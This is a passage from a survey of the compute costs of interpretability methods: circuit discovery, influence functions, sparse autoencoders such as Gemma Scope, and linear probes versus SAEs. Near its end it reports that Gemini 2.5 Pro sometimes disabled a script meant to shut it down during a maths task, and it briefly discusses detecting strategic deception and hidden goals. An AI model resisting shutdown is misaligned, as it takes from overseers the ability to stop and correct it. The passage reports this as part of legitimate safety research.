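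Causal scrubbing does not seem to have caught on as a full test, but researchers did adopt one part of it, which is replacing activations with real ones from other inputs. Conmy and colleagues cite causal scrubbing as the reason to do this, since zeros or averages can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Kramár and colleagues also use real activations. But Zhang and Wang's review of how researchers validate circuits lists several newer tests and benchmarks and omits causal scrubbing. Redwood moved most of its effort to AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they are untrustworthy.

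The main reason for this is probably the skilled labour involved, not compute. Causal scrubbing takes many runs of the model but no training. It also requires a precise hypothesis about every component in the circuit. An automated search that returns 68 edges doesn't provide these hypotheses, so someone has to work out what each edge carries.

CircuitLasso, a method from 2026, went in the opposite direction and dropped interventions from the search altogether. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, run the model once on each prompt, store the activations in a matrix X and look for a matrix of links A that minimises

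‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term is the error in predicting each component from earlier ones. The second is a penalty that pushes most links to zero, and the remaining links form the circuit. The method needs no backward pass.

On 17 test tasks, most of them small artificial transformers with a known circuit, CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds, compared with 49.1 for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. CircuitLasso got an average of 3.2 edges wrong, and the other method got 3.0 wrong. This threefold speedup is modest compared with the earlier drop from 32,000 passes to three, but it matters more for sparse autoencoders because their dictionaries are large. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso selected the latents relevant to a classification task in 107 seconds, while an intervention-based method took 908.

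The drawback is that a link in the circuit may be only a correlation. Yin and colleagues found such a link between a latent for hunger and thirst and a later latent for words such as "himself", and suspect that it arises because the two often occur in the same sentences. They warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. They also removed latents from GPT-2 Small to confirm that the circuits affected its predictions, so causal tests still have a role after the search, at least on a small model.

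### Retraining and influence functions

The reference test for training data takes even more compute. Removing a suspect document and retraining the billion-parameter model from the first section would take just under 70 H100-hours. Testing a thousand documents one at a time would take almost 70,000 H100-hours, and random differences between training runs would probably obscure the effect of any single document.

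Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Suppose that training example z gets slightly more weight, ε, in the loss that training minimises. To a first approximation, the best parameters then shift by −ε H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H now contains the second derivatives of the total loss with respect to the parameters. If f measures the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of a certain answer, its rate of change is

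influence of z on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. An approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of H with two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the scale of the result. For a layer with d inputs and d outputs, this reduces the work of inversion from the order of d⁶ to d³.

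The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss with a bowl-shaped surface around it, which is not true of language models. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that influence estimates for neural networks often disagree with the results of retraining. The estimates agree better with the effect of a small further adjustment that keeps the model close to its trained state. When Anthropic researchers applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters in 2023, they checked the approximation against the effect of this adjustment on smaller networks. Retraining, the original test, took too much compute and was also a poor match for what the method estimates.

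Influence functions also take a lot of compute, because they need a gradient for every training example under consideration. Computing these for the whole corpus takes about as much compute as training the model once. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) avoid most of this computation. They look for the examples that produced a particular attention head, so they need gradients only for that head's parameters, and they examine only the stretch of training in which the head appears. For the smallest model, this was 1,000 steps, or about 0.7% of the full run.

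The main subject was induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. The most influential examples were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX code and even strings of gibberish.

Chen and colleagues then ran the reference test by retraining models with the most influential examples removed or duplicated, changing at most about 10% of the data in the chosen stretch. The heads formed later when these examples were removed and earlier when they were duplicated, while changing the same number of random examples had little effect. In both cases the heads eventually reached a similar strength, so the examples affected when the heads formed more than whether they did.

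| Model | Tracing, A100 GPU-hours | Retraining check |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 11.6 | Yes |
| Pythia, 31 million | 14 | Yes |
| Pythia, 70 million | 16.8 | Yes |
| Pythia, 160 million | 47.3 | Yes |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 80 | No |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 384 | No |

Chen and colleagues say in one place that the compute needed for tracing grows approximately linearly with model size, and in another that it grows sub-linearly. Both descriptions are defensible. From the smallest model to the largest, parameters increase 500-fold and GPU-hours 33-fold, perhaps because overheads dominate for tiny models. Between the two OLMo-2 models, nominal size increases sevenfold and compute almost fivefold, which is closer to linear but still slower than the growth in size.

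Chen and colleagues ran the retraining checks only on models of up to 160 million parameters, mainly, they say, because of the compute required. For the two larger models, they read the top-ranked examples and judged that these showed meaningful patterns, which is much weaker evidence than retraining would provide.

Checking the 7-billion-parameter model could have meant retraining it only until its induction heads formed. If that took the same number of tokens as in the smallest model, about 2.1 billion, each run would require 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2.1 × 10⁹ = 8.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about 245 A100-hours. The check would need four runs, removing or duplicating either influential or random examples, for a total of about 1,000 A100-hours. The whole project used approximately 800 GPU-hours for training and evaluation, so the omission is understandable, but the group with eight A100s could run the check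 in less than a week. This shortcut would not work for a behaviour that develops gradually throughout training, because the comparison would have to cover most of the run.

Small models may offer another way to save compute. Chen and colleagues generated artificial text from patterns they found using the 14-million-parameter model and added it to the 160-million-parameter model's training data. The larger model's induction score rose by about 10%, compared with under 3% when the text was based on its own influential examples. Induction heads are unusually simple and appear in models of many sizes, so this result is weak evidence about behaviours that only large models have.

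### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, searches the trillions of tokens in a model's training data for long word-for-word matches with its answer and shows the user the matching documents within seconds. It doesn't test whether those documents caused the answer. The search uses a prebuilt index of the text and no gradients. The index is built once, and the compute this takes depends on the amount of text, so tracing an answer from a larger model trained on the same data takes no more compute.

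A match does not show that the document caused the answer. The model might have produced the same sentence without it, and the documents from which it learned a fact may have used different words. The institute cautions against treating matches as causes. Matches can still help someone check whether a claim has a source or whether the model has copied a passage. Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot use OLMoTrace or influence functions to trace those models' answers.

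## Sparse autoencoders: a costly tool supplied by a few laboratories

Patching and its gradient-based estimates show which components of a model matter, but researchers first have to choose which components to test. Neurons are a poor choice because a neuron often has no single meaning, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope of finding better components. SAEs spread quickly even though they take far more compute than gradient estimates, largely because a few companies trained big collections of them and gave some away.

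### Training an SAE

To train an SAE, a researcher runs the model on a large sample of text and records the activation h at one place in the model for each token. The encoder scores every latent and sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves the list z. Each latent also has a direction, a list of numbers as long as h, and the decoder adds up the active latents' directions, weighted by their values in z, to produce the reconstruction ĥ. Training makes this quantity small:

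‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · S(z)

S(z) measures how much of the dictionary the SAE used for this token, and λ sets how heavily that use is penalized. Without this penalty, an SAE could reconstruct activations very well by using thousands of latents at once, none of which would need to be interpretable.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the report on Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, penalised the sum of the values in z, each weighted by the length of its latent's direction. This penalty grows with the size of the values as well as their number, so the SAE tends to underestimate how active its latents are. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) penalised the number of active latents instead and gave each latent its own threshold, below which its value becomes zero. *Scaling and Evaluating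 Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest scores. This also saves compute, because researchers no longer have to train several SAEs to find the λ that gives the desired sparsity.

An SAE with n latents for d-dimensional activations has about 2dn parameters, so training it takes about 12dn FLOPs per token. Doubling n doubles the compute per token, and a larger SAE also needs more tokens, because each latent has to be active on enough examples to be trained well.

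The compute also grows with the number of places in the model that researchers want to cover. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) gives the total for a model with L layers as A + LT, where A is the compute for running the model to collect activations and T is the compute for training one SAE. In the sixteen-layer example from the first section, A was about 4% of the total. The largest collections cover three sites in each layer (the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the residual stream), which roughly triples LT.

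The formula assumes that researchers run the model only once, which usually means storing the activations. Activations for eight billion tokens from a single site of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, take up about 100 tebibytes of disk. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. The disks also have to be fast, because training one SAE on this model without delays requires reading more than a gibibyte per second. The team therefore built servers that feed the same data to several training jobs. A group without such equipment can generate activations during training instead, which works well if it already knows what settings it wants.

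### Two very large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They chose the residual stream partly because its activation vectors are shorter than those inside the feed-forward block, which reduced the compute needed for training. They found many latents, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code and deception. But much of the compute was wasted. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE were never active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which therefore had only about 12 million working latents.

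Even that dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the Anthropic team found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. As a rough rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. If the number of training tokens must grow in proportion to the number of latents, compute grows with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million working latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times (83²) as much compute for this one layer. The team thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, and concluded that the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

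This conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. A model's limited number of parameters limits how many features it can represent, and the true total may be well below the extrapolated one. A concept without its own latent may also be visible in a combination of others. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and one for New York State would together identify New York City. But someone searching for a dangerous concept would have to know which combination to look for, which removes much of the benefit of having a dictionary.

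Gao and colleagues trained OpenAI's largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained inactive latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7% of the latents were inactive at the end of training, leaving about 15 million working ones. Anthropic got fewer from an SAE with twice as many latents, so better training methods can reduce the compute needed for a given number of working latents.

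This SAE's quality is hard to judge because two reasonable measures give very different results. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

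### Halving the error takes 3,800 times the compute

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4 with different amounts of compute and fitted a curve to the results:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. L is the reconstruction error, divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. The 0.09 is the error that would remain no matter how much compute went into training, and the second term is the error that more compute can reduce. Halving the second term requires 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times as much compute.

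| SAE compute as a share of GPT-4's pretraining | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| One ten-millionth | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 3.8% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The fitted runs cover roughly the range of the first three rows, and the last two rows are extrapolations. By this curve, getting from the third row to the fourth takes 3.8% of GPT-4's pretraining compute for a single layer. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI has not published the number) and each needed as much, the total would be 3.8 times its pretraining compute. This agrees with the Anthropic team's expectation, but it relies on extending the curve more than three orders of magnitude beyond the data.

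The result is also very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.084, halving the reducible error would take about 1,000 times the compute, and with 0.07 it would take about 20,000 times. The smallest SAEs did not fit the curve. The irreducible error of 0.09 was also estimated from the fit, and a different estimate would change the exponent. Gao and colleagues had not expected an irreducible error at first. They suggest that activations may contain noise, or structure that SAEs cannot capture.

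More basically, lower error does not guarantee better latents. With enough latents, an SAE could have one for every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues call it "arguably unprincipled" to choose an SAE's size by this kind of curve, because a wider dictionary makes low error easier to reach. When they trained SAEs until the error stopped falling, the number of tokens needed grew as n^0.65, more slowly than the proportional growth Anthropic had assumed. At that rate, 83 times as many latents would take about 1,500 times the compute instead of 7,000. But they say this trend must eventually break down, since each latent would otherwise be trained on almost no examples.

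Both teams suggested a mixture of experts, which could reduce the compute needed by passing each activation through only part of the dictionary. Growth in the models being studied has the opposite effect. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error with the same number active, and adding latents reduced their error less.

### Gemma Scope

Anthropic and OpenAI each studied one layer of a model that outsiders could not download. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released SAEs for every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for a few layers of Gemma 2 27B. The main collection has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents. The full release has more than 2,000 SAEs, counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind said they took on the project because the high cost of training a full set kept researchers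 outside industry from doing ambitious work.

Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope* (2024) puts its compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, while the technical paper puts it at over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3. These figures agree. Training Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens took 6 × 9 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹² = 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, 15% of which is 6.5 × 10²². Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, 20% of which is 6.3 × 10²². The 15% share would be smaller if it counted the compute that a larger model used to generate training targets for Gemma 2 9B. The group with eight A100s would need about two and a half years to do as much computation as Gemma Scope required.

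Most of the compute probably went into training the SAEs rather than running Gemma. Each wide SAE for the 9B model has 131,072 latents for an activation of 3,584 numbers, or about 940 million parameters, and training it on 8 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. With three sites in each of 42 layers and about five levels of sparsity, there are 630 of these SAEs. Training them all takes 2.8 × 10²² FLOPs, over 40% of the project's total compute. Running the model once on the same tokens takes only 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. But a separate run for each of the 630 SAEs could have taken up to 9 × 10²² FLOPs in all, more than the whole project used, so it made sense for the team to save about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk.

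Google used much of the compute to train autoencoders at five levels of sparsity, because nobody knows which level is best and different uses may need different ones. A reliable way to choose the level in advance would have saved up to four-fifths of the compute.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a second collection, for all sizes of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, almost five times as much as the first, and trained more than a trillion parameters, but it gives no figure for compute. The new collection includes SAEs for chat versions of the models, whereas the first had them for only a few layers of one chat model. It also includes transcoders for every layer.

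*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) was still constrained by compute in two ways. Only the two smallest models got cross-layer transcoders, whose parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. The team also trained extra SAEs with different random seeds at four layers of each model, but for only one combination of width and sparsity. Users can now check, without training anything, whether a latent reappears under another seed, but only for those few SAEs.

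### Reusing what already exists

Several research groups have tried to reduce the compute needed by training fewer SAEs. Ghilardi and colleagues train one SAE for each group of neighbouring layers. They use the angles between layers' activations to measure similarity, merge the most similar layers, and stop before the layers within a group differ too much. During training, each activation comes from a random layer in the group, so a grouped SAE takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one. In the sixteen-layer example, using eight groups would reduce the total by 48%, from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

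On three Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, grouping saved up to half of the training compute but made the reconstructions slightly worse. Giving every layer its own smaller SAE would save the same amount, but the grouped SAEs had 3% to 6% less error. The approach depends on neighbouring layers being similar, and these experiments don't show whether they are similar enough in much larger models.

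Google also reused SAEs to build new ones. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues started from the SAEs for the corresponding base models and trained them further on the chat models' own responses. They also built their multi-layer models from finished single-layer SAEs, skipping latents that duplicated one from an earlier layer.

The same team fine-tuned some SAEs end to end to make them more faithful. An ordinary SAE is trained to reproduce every part of an activation, including parts that hardly affect the model's output. End-to-end training instead penalises an SAE when its reconstruction changes the model's predictions. This requires running the rest of the model forwards and backwards at every step, so the team used it for only some of the SAEs, in a short phase at the end of training.

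Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE fixed and adjusted the model instead. They added small matrices to the model's layers and trained only those, so that the model would make its usual predictions while using the SAE's reconstructions. On Gemma 2 2B, training an ordinary SAE and then adjusting the model took 12 hours, while end-to-end training took 243 hours to reach the same accuracy. At a lower level of accuracy, the times were 12 and 37 hours. This method has a drawback for auditing, because the adjusted model is no longer quite the one that the developer released.

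A team interested in only one subject can save even more. One experiment on an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model used textbooks with 1 million to 10 million tokens per subject and compared three ways to get latents for each subject: training an existing general SAE further on the textbooks, training a small new SAE on them, and training a small SAE only on what the general one failed to reconstruct. Running the model on 10 million tokens takes less than ten minutes on an A100, and the small SAE adds very little time.

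Further training of the general SAE gave good reconstructions but almost no new latents, because its latents stayed so close to the originals that their explanations did not change. The SAE trained on the leftover error found rarer and newer latents, and in a blind comparison two raters judged them more specific to the subject than those from the small new SAE. Training on the leftover error could be a sensible way to look for latents about a subject such as bioweapons. But it only works for subjects that someone thought to check, and an important reason to train a general SAE is to find concepts that nobody thought of.

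### A million latents on one GPU

Memory often limits the width of an SAE before compute does. Training software usually keeps 16 bytes for each parameter, including eight for two running averages that the optimizer uses to size each update. An SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B has 4.8 billion parameters and would need 77 GB, leaving about 3 GB of an 80 GB chip for Gemma and the intermediate results.

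*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, published in 2026 by chanind-goodfire, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, tests whether using fewer bits for each value can save memory. It compares eleven combinations of precision on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Storing the parameters with 16 bits instead of 32 did no measurable harm, and cutting the running averages to 8 bits saved a lot more memory. Together with recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them, this made it possible to train a million-latent SAE on the same H100 that held Gemma.

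This run lasted only 200 steps and used about 820,000 tokens, fewer than the number of latents in the SAE. It shows that the training fits in memory, but not that the resulting SAE would be any good. At 0.78 seconds per step, training on the 16 billion tokens that Google used for its million-latent SAEs would take about five weeks, which is slow but feasible for a small group.

The 8-bit averages looked harmless on SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. On its 113 classification tasks, the score for Gemma fell by 0.0027, less than the 0.0056 difference between identical full-precision runs with different random seeds. But the Goodfire study measured reconstruction error on a few kinds of token left out of training. For the tokens at the start of each sequence, whose activations in Gemma are about 14 times as large as those of ordinary tokens, the error was 23 times as large as with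 full precision. SAEBench averages over hundreds of thousands of mostly ordinary tokens, so its scores did not reveal the larger error.

The error arose because the activations were unusually large, not because the tokens were new to the SAE. Another kind of token that the SAE had never seen, with smaller activations than usual, caused no trouble. The problem was also much milder in Qwen, where the error was only 5.6 times as large. The result means that a compute-saving method can pass the standard test and still cause serious errors on particular inputs. It doesn't mean that 8-bit training makes SAEs unable to detect rare concepts.

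Stochastic rounding fixes most of the problem. With ordinary rounding, a value that should grow from 3 to 3.2 goes back to 3 every time, so the change is lost. Stochastic rounding turns 3.2 into 4 one time in five and into 3 otherwise, so small changes are preserved on average. This reduced the error on Gemma's sequence-start tokens from 23 times the full-precision level to 2.1 times. It needed no extra memory and made each step about 1.6% slower.

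Storing the running averages in 16 bits may be better still where memory allows. In a single run, this gave an error 1.2 times the full-precision level. With a million latents, the 16-bit version takes 9 gibibytes more than the 8-bit version but should still fit on an H100.

8-bit training also caused a problem for SAEs that learn a threshold for each latent, as Google's do. With otherwise identical settings, full-precision training produced an SAE with 17 active latents per token, while 8-bit training produced one with 70 because rounding wiped out most of the updates to the thresholds. Keeping only the thresholds' averages in full precision largely solved this, though the evidence comes from one short run.

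### One-dollar experiments and free downloads

Small SAEs take very little compute to train. Training six of them, each with 16,000 latents, on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B over 200 million tokens costs about $1, including the compute to generate the activations. This figure is plausible because the job takes about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or a little over half an hour on an H100. Gemma Scope took roughly 60,000 times as much compute.

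A one-dollar run is big enough to test a new design, so researchers could try many ideas without a company's budget. Some of the results were then used in the large collections. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries of increasing width, can be tested at this scale, and Google used the technique in Gemma Scope 2.

Small runs are less useful for learning what a much wider dictionary would add, and the usual benchmark shows little benefit from width. In the Goodfire study, SAEs with 32,768 to 524,288 latents all scored between 0.77 and 0.79 on the classification tasks, where 0.5 is chance and a classifier with access to the full activations scored 0.93. Anthropic found that wider dictionaries contain rarer concepts, but the benchmark tests fairly common ones, so it hardly measures this difference. A researcher who relies on the benchmark would reasonably stop at a small SAE.

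Most groups that need SAEs on every layer download them. Training Gemma Scope took 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs, equivalent to about 180,000 A100-hours. If a hundred teams use the collection, each one's share is 1,800 hours, or less than ten days on eight A100s. A new collection has to be trained for each new model, as Google did for Gemma 3.

Outsiders can make full use of a released SAE only if they can run the model it was made for. OpenAI released its training code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 and an online viewer for the latents it found in GPT-4. People can look at texts that activate a GPT-4 latent, but without GPT-4's weights they cannot change the latent and see how the output changes.

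The downloads have influenced which models researchers study. Google DeepMind said it wanted Gemma 2 to become the best model family for open research of this kind, and it seems to have come close. CircuitLasso and Guided-AP, the circuit-finding and patching methods from 2026 described earlier, were both tested on Gemma 2 9B, although the model was about two years old by then. The collection may also have steered researchers towards particular layers. Layer 12 is the only layer of Gemma 2 2B for which Google trained SAEs at all seven dictionary widths. Chen, Engels and Tegmark used layer 12 for most of their experiments, and so did the Goodfire study, which trained its own SAEs and could have used any layer. The downloads are probably not the only reason for this choice, because layer 12 is near the middle of the model, where many researchers expect to find abstract concepts.

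Concentrating on a few models makes results easier to compare, but researchers could mistake a quirk of Gemma 2 for a general fact about language models. More suppliers would reduce that risk, and some have appeared. Chen, Engels and Tegmark also used Llama Scope, a free collection for Llama 3.1 8B. In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters.

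The Qwen Team's release paper, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), presents SAEs as tools for developers as well as researchers. In one example, a model given an English prompt began mixing Chinese into its answer. The team found a highly active latent for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English. They also used SAE latents during training to make such mixing less common.

Google's interpretability researchers had become more selective by their second release. McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were less excited about basic research on new SAE designs than about using SAEs to trace circuits and debug strange behaviour in real models. Their list of open problems includes finding practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines, which take a tiny fraction of the compute.

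## Linear probes against sparse autoencoders

Because Gemma Scope is free, researchers can compare its SAEs with linear probes on Gemma 2 without paying to train SAEs, so the price of training cannot affect the result. Two teams published large comparisons of this kind in early 2025, and simpler methods did better than SAEs in both.

### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) gathered 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The tasks included deciding whether a headline had made the front page, whether a place was in Manhattan, and whether a tweet expressed happiness. Team member Senthooran Rajamanoharan had helped build Gemma Scope, so the team had no obvious motive to make SAEs look bad.

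The researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and saved the last token's activation at layer 20. They fitted five standard classifiers to these activations, including logistic regression, which is the usual linear probe. To make an SAE probe, they passed the same activations through a Gemma Scope SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those latents.

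An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot add information, but researchers hoped they would make the existing information easier to use. If one latent already represents living rooms, a classifier should need only a few examples to find it, and should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. SAE probes should therefore have their biggest advantage when the data are scarce or flawed.

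With hundreds of SAEs to choose from, one will beat the probe on any given test by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the method that scores best on validation data, and recorded that method's score on separate test data. They did this first without SAE probes among the options, then with them. Adding SAE probes can lower the test score. For example, if the best ordinary classifier scores 0.92 in validation and 0.91 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.93 and 0.89, the practitioner switches to the SAE probe and the test score drops by 0.02.

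With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team then reduced the number of training examples to as few as two, and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The practitioner chose SAE probes on as many as 40 tasks under these conditions, but the average score still did not improve. SAE probes also gave no benefit when the team flipped up to half of the training labels at random.

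In the last experiment, the test data differed from the training data. For example, the team translated some texts into another language and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the full activations usually did better than the SAE probe, partly because some latents had picked up accidental patterns. In a task about the phrase "living room", one of the eight latents responded to equipment for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score by 0.024 on that task and by 0.052 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

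Readable latents make such mistakes easier to spot, but the team found that simple methods without an SAE could expose accidental patterns and mislabelled data about as well. The width of the SAE made little difference to the scores, so the extra compute for a million-latent dictionary brought little benefit here. SAEs with more active latents did better, even though the method relies on having few of them.

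### AxBench

Researchers want to use SAEs to steer models as well as to detect concepts. Steering means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. It took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope's latents. This should have favoured SAEs, because every concept already had a latent with that label.

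For each concept, the training set had 144 examples. A small OpenAI model wrote 72 responses that worked the concept in, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary ones. The simplest method, difference-in-means, averages the activations for each group and subtracts:

w = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

To detect the concept in a new text, a researcher takes the dot product of each activation with w. To steer the model, she adds a multiple of w to the activations while it writes. The detection test included difficult cases in which a word from the concept's subject area appeared in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent response about the concept therefore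 scored zero if it ignored the instruction.

Prompting the model to include the concept steered it best, and finetuning came next. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and it did better than SAEs at both detection and steering. A new method from Wu and colleagues, which learns one vector per concept for both tasks, was competitive at each.

Wu and colleagues kept the training sets small so that their methods would be "practical and cost-effective alternatives to SAEs". Each generated example cost less than $0.00006, so the labelled data for one concept cost less than a cent. At that price, data for 16,000 concepts, the number of latents in a small SAE, would cost under $140. Probes' need for labels is therefore a weak objection to them when someone can describe the concept and a language model can write examples of it.

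Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that AxBench had been unfair to SAEs. When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs came close to the performance of LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains small matrices added to the model. This suggests that SAE dictionaries contain directions that steer well and that the standard labels are a poor way to find them. But a team with labelled examples could compute a steering vector from them without an SAE, so the result doesn't show that training an SAE for this purpose would be worthwhile.

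### Concepts that nobody has labelled

In a 2025 progress update called *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Kramár and others at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving SAE research a lower priority. They had expected a classifier built from a few readable latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. In at least one case, though, an outside team found that SAEs made better detectors of personal information, except when all the text was in English.

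SAEs gave better results when the researchers did not know what they were looking for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, Nanda said that SAEs are "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour. Probes and steering vectors worked better when he already knew which concept he wanted to detect or manipulate.

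In one example, from a project on why models make things up, two researchers supervised by Nanda's team found latents that seemed to be active when a model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. Changing these latents could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or refuse a simple question it could normally answer. A probe could detect the same signal, but only after someone had thought to look for it.

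This use may not require a new SAE for every model. In a study that Google DeepMind cites, researchers fed responses from several leading chatbots to open models and applied SAEs to the open models' activations. They found that xAI's Grok 4 was unusually cautious, although they had no access to its weights. An existing SAE can therefore help researchers study a model other than the one it was trained on, as long as the question concerns what that model writes.

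Labels can also be hard to get for a familiar concept. A language model can write 72 passages about bridges for less than a cent, but a passage about lying is not an example of a model lying. Someone has to find real cases and show that the model was deceiving and not just mistaken, so the probe may take a lot of labour even though it needs very little compute. A detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

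SAEs now also compete with other methods that need no labels. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons already in open models, choosing them by the texts that activate them and by their effect on the output. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. If these results hold on larger models, the case for SAEs will depend on whether they reveal things that neurons don't.

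### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, then measure progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a test researchers can run on today's models to tell whether they are getting closer to a goal for future ones. For example, one group might train a model to have a hidden goal and ask another group to find it.

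The team gave three main reasons. Models had become capable enough to show behaviours worth studying, such as recognising when they are being tested. Existing techniques worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models that act over many steps. The researchers were also "disappointed by the amount of progress" from the ambitious approach, including their own. In the first half of 2024 they had improved how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but they could not say what a given improvement would let anyone do.

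None of those reasons is a lack of compute. The team comes closest to an argument about resources when it says SAEs "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". That investment includes researchers' time as well as compute, and for a group at Google the time was probably scarcer. The team also thinks it would have struggled to reach this conclusion without testing SAEs on practical tasks.

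Elsewhere, the post does treat the resources that methods require as a reason for the order in which to try them. The team begins with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and moves on only when they fail. It followed this rule when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. White-box methods, which examine weights and activations, took a lot of resources to apply to such a large model, so the researchers started with its reasoning. The reasoning seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation.

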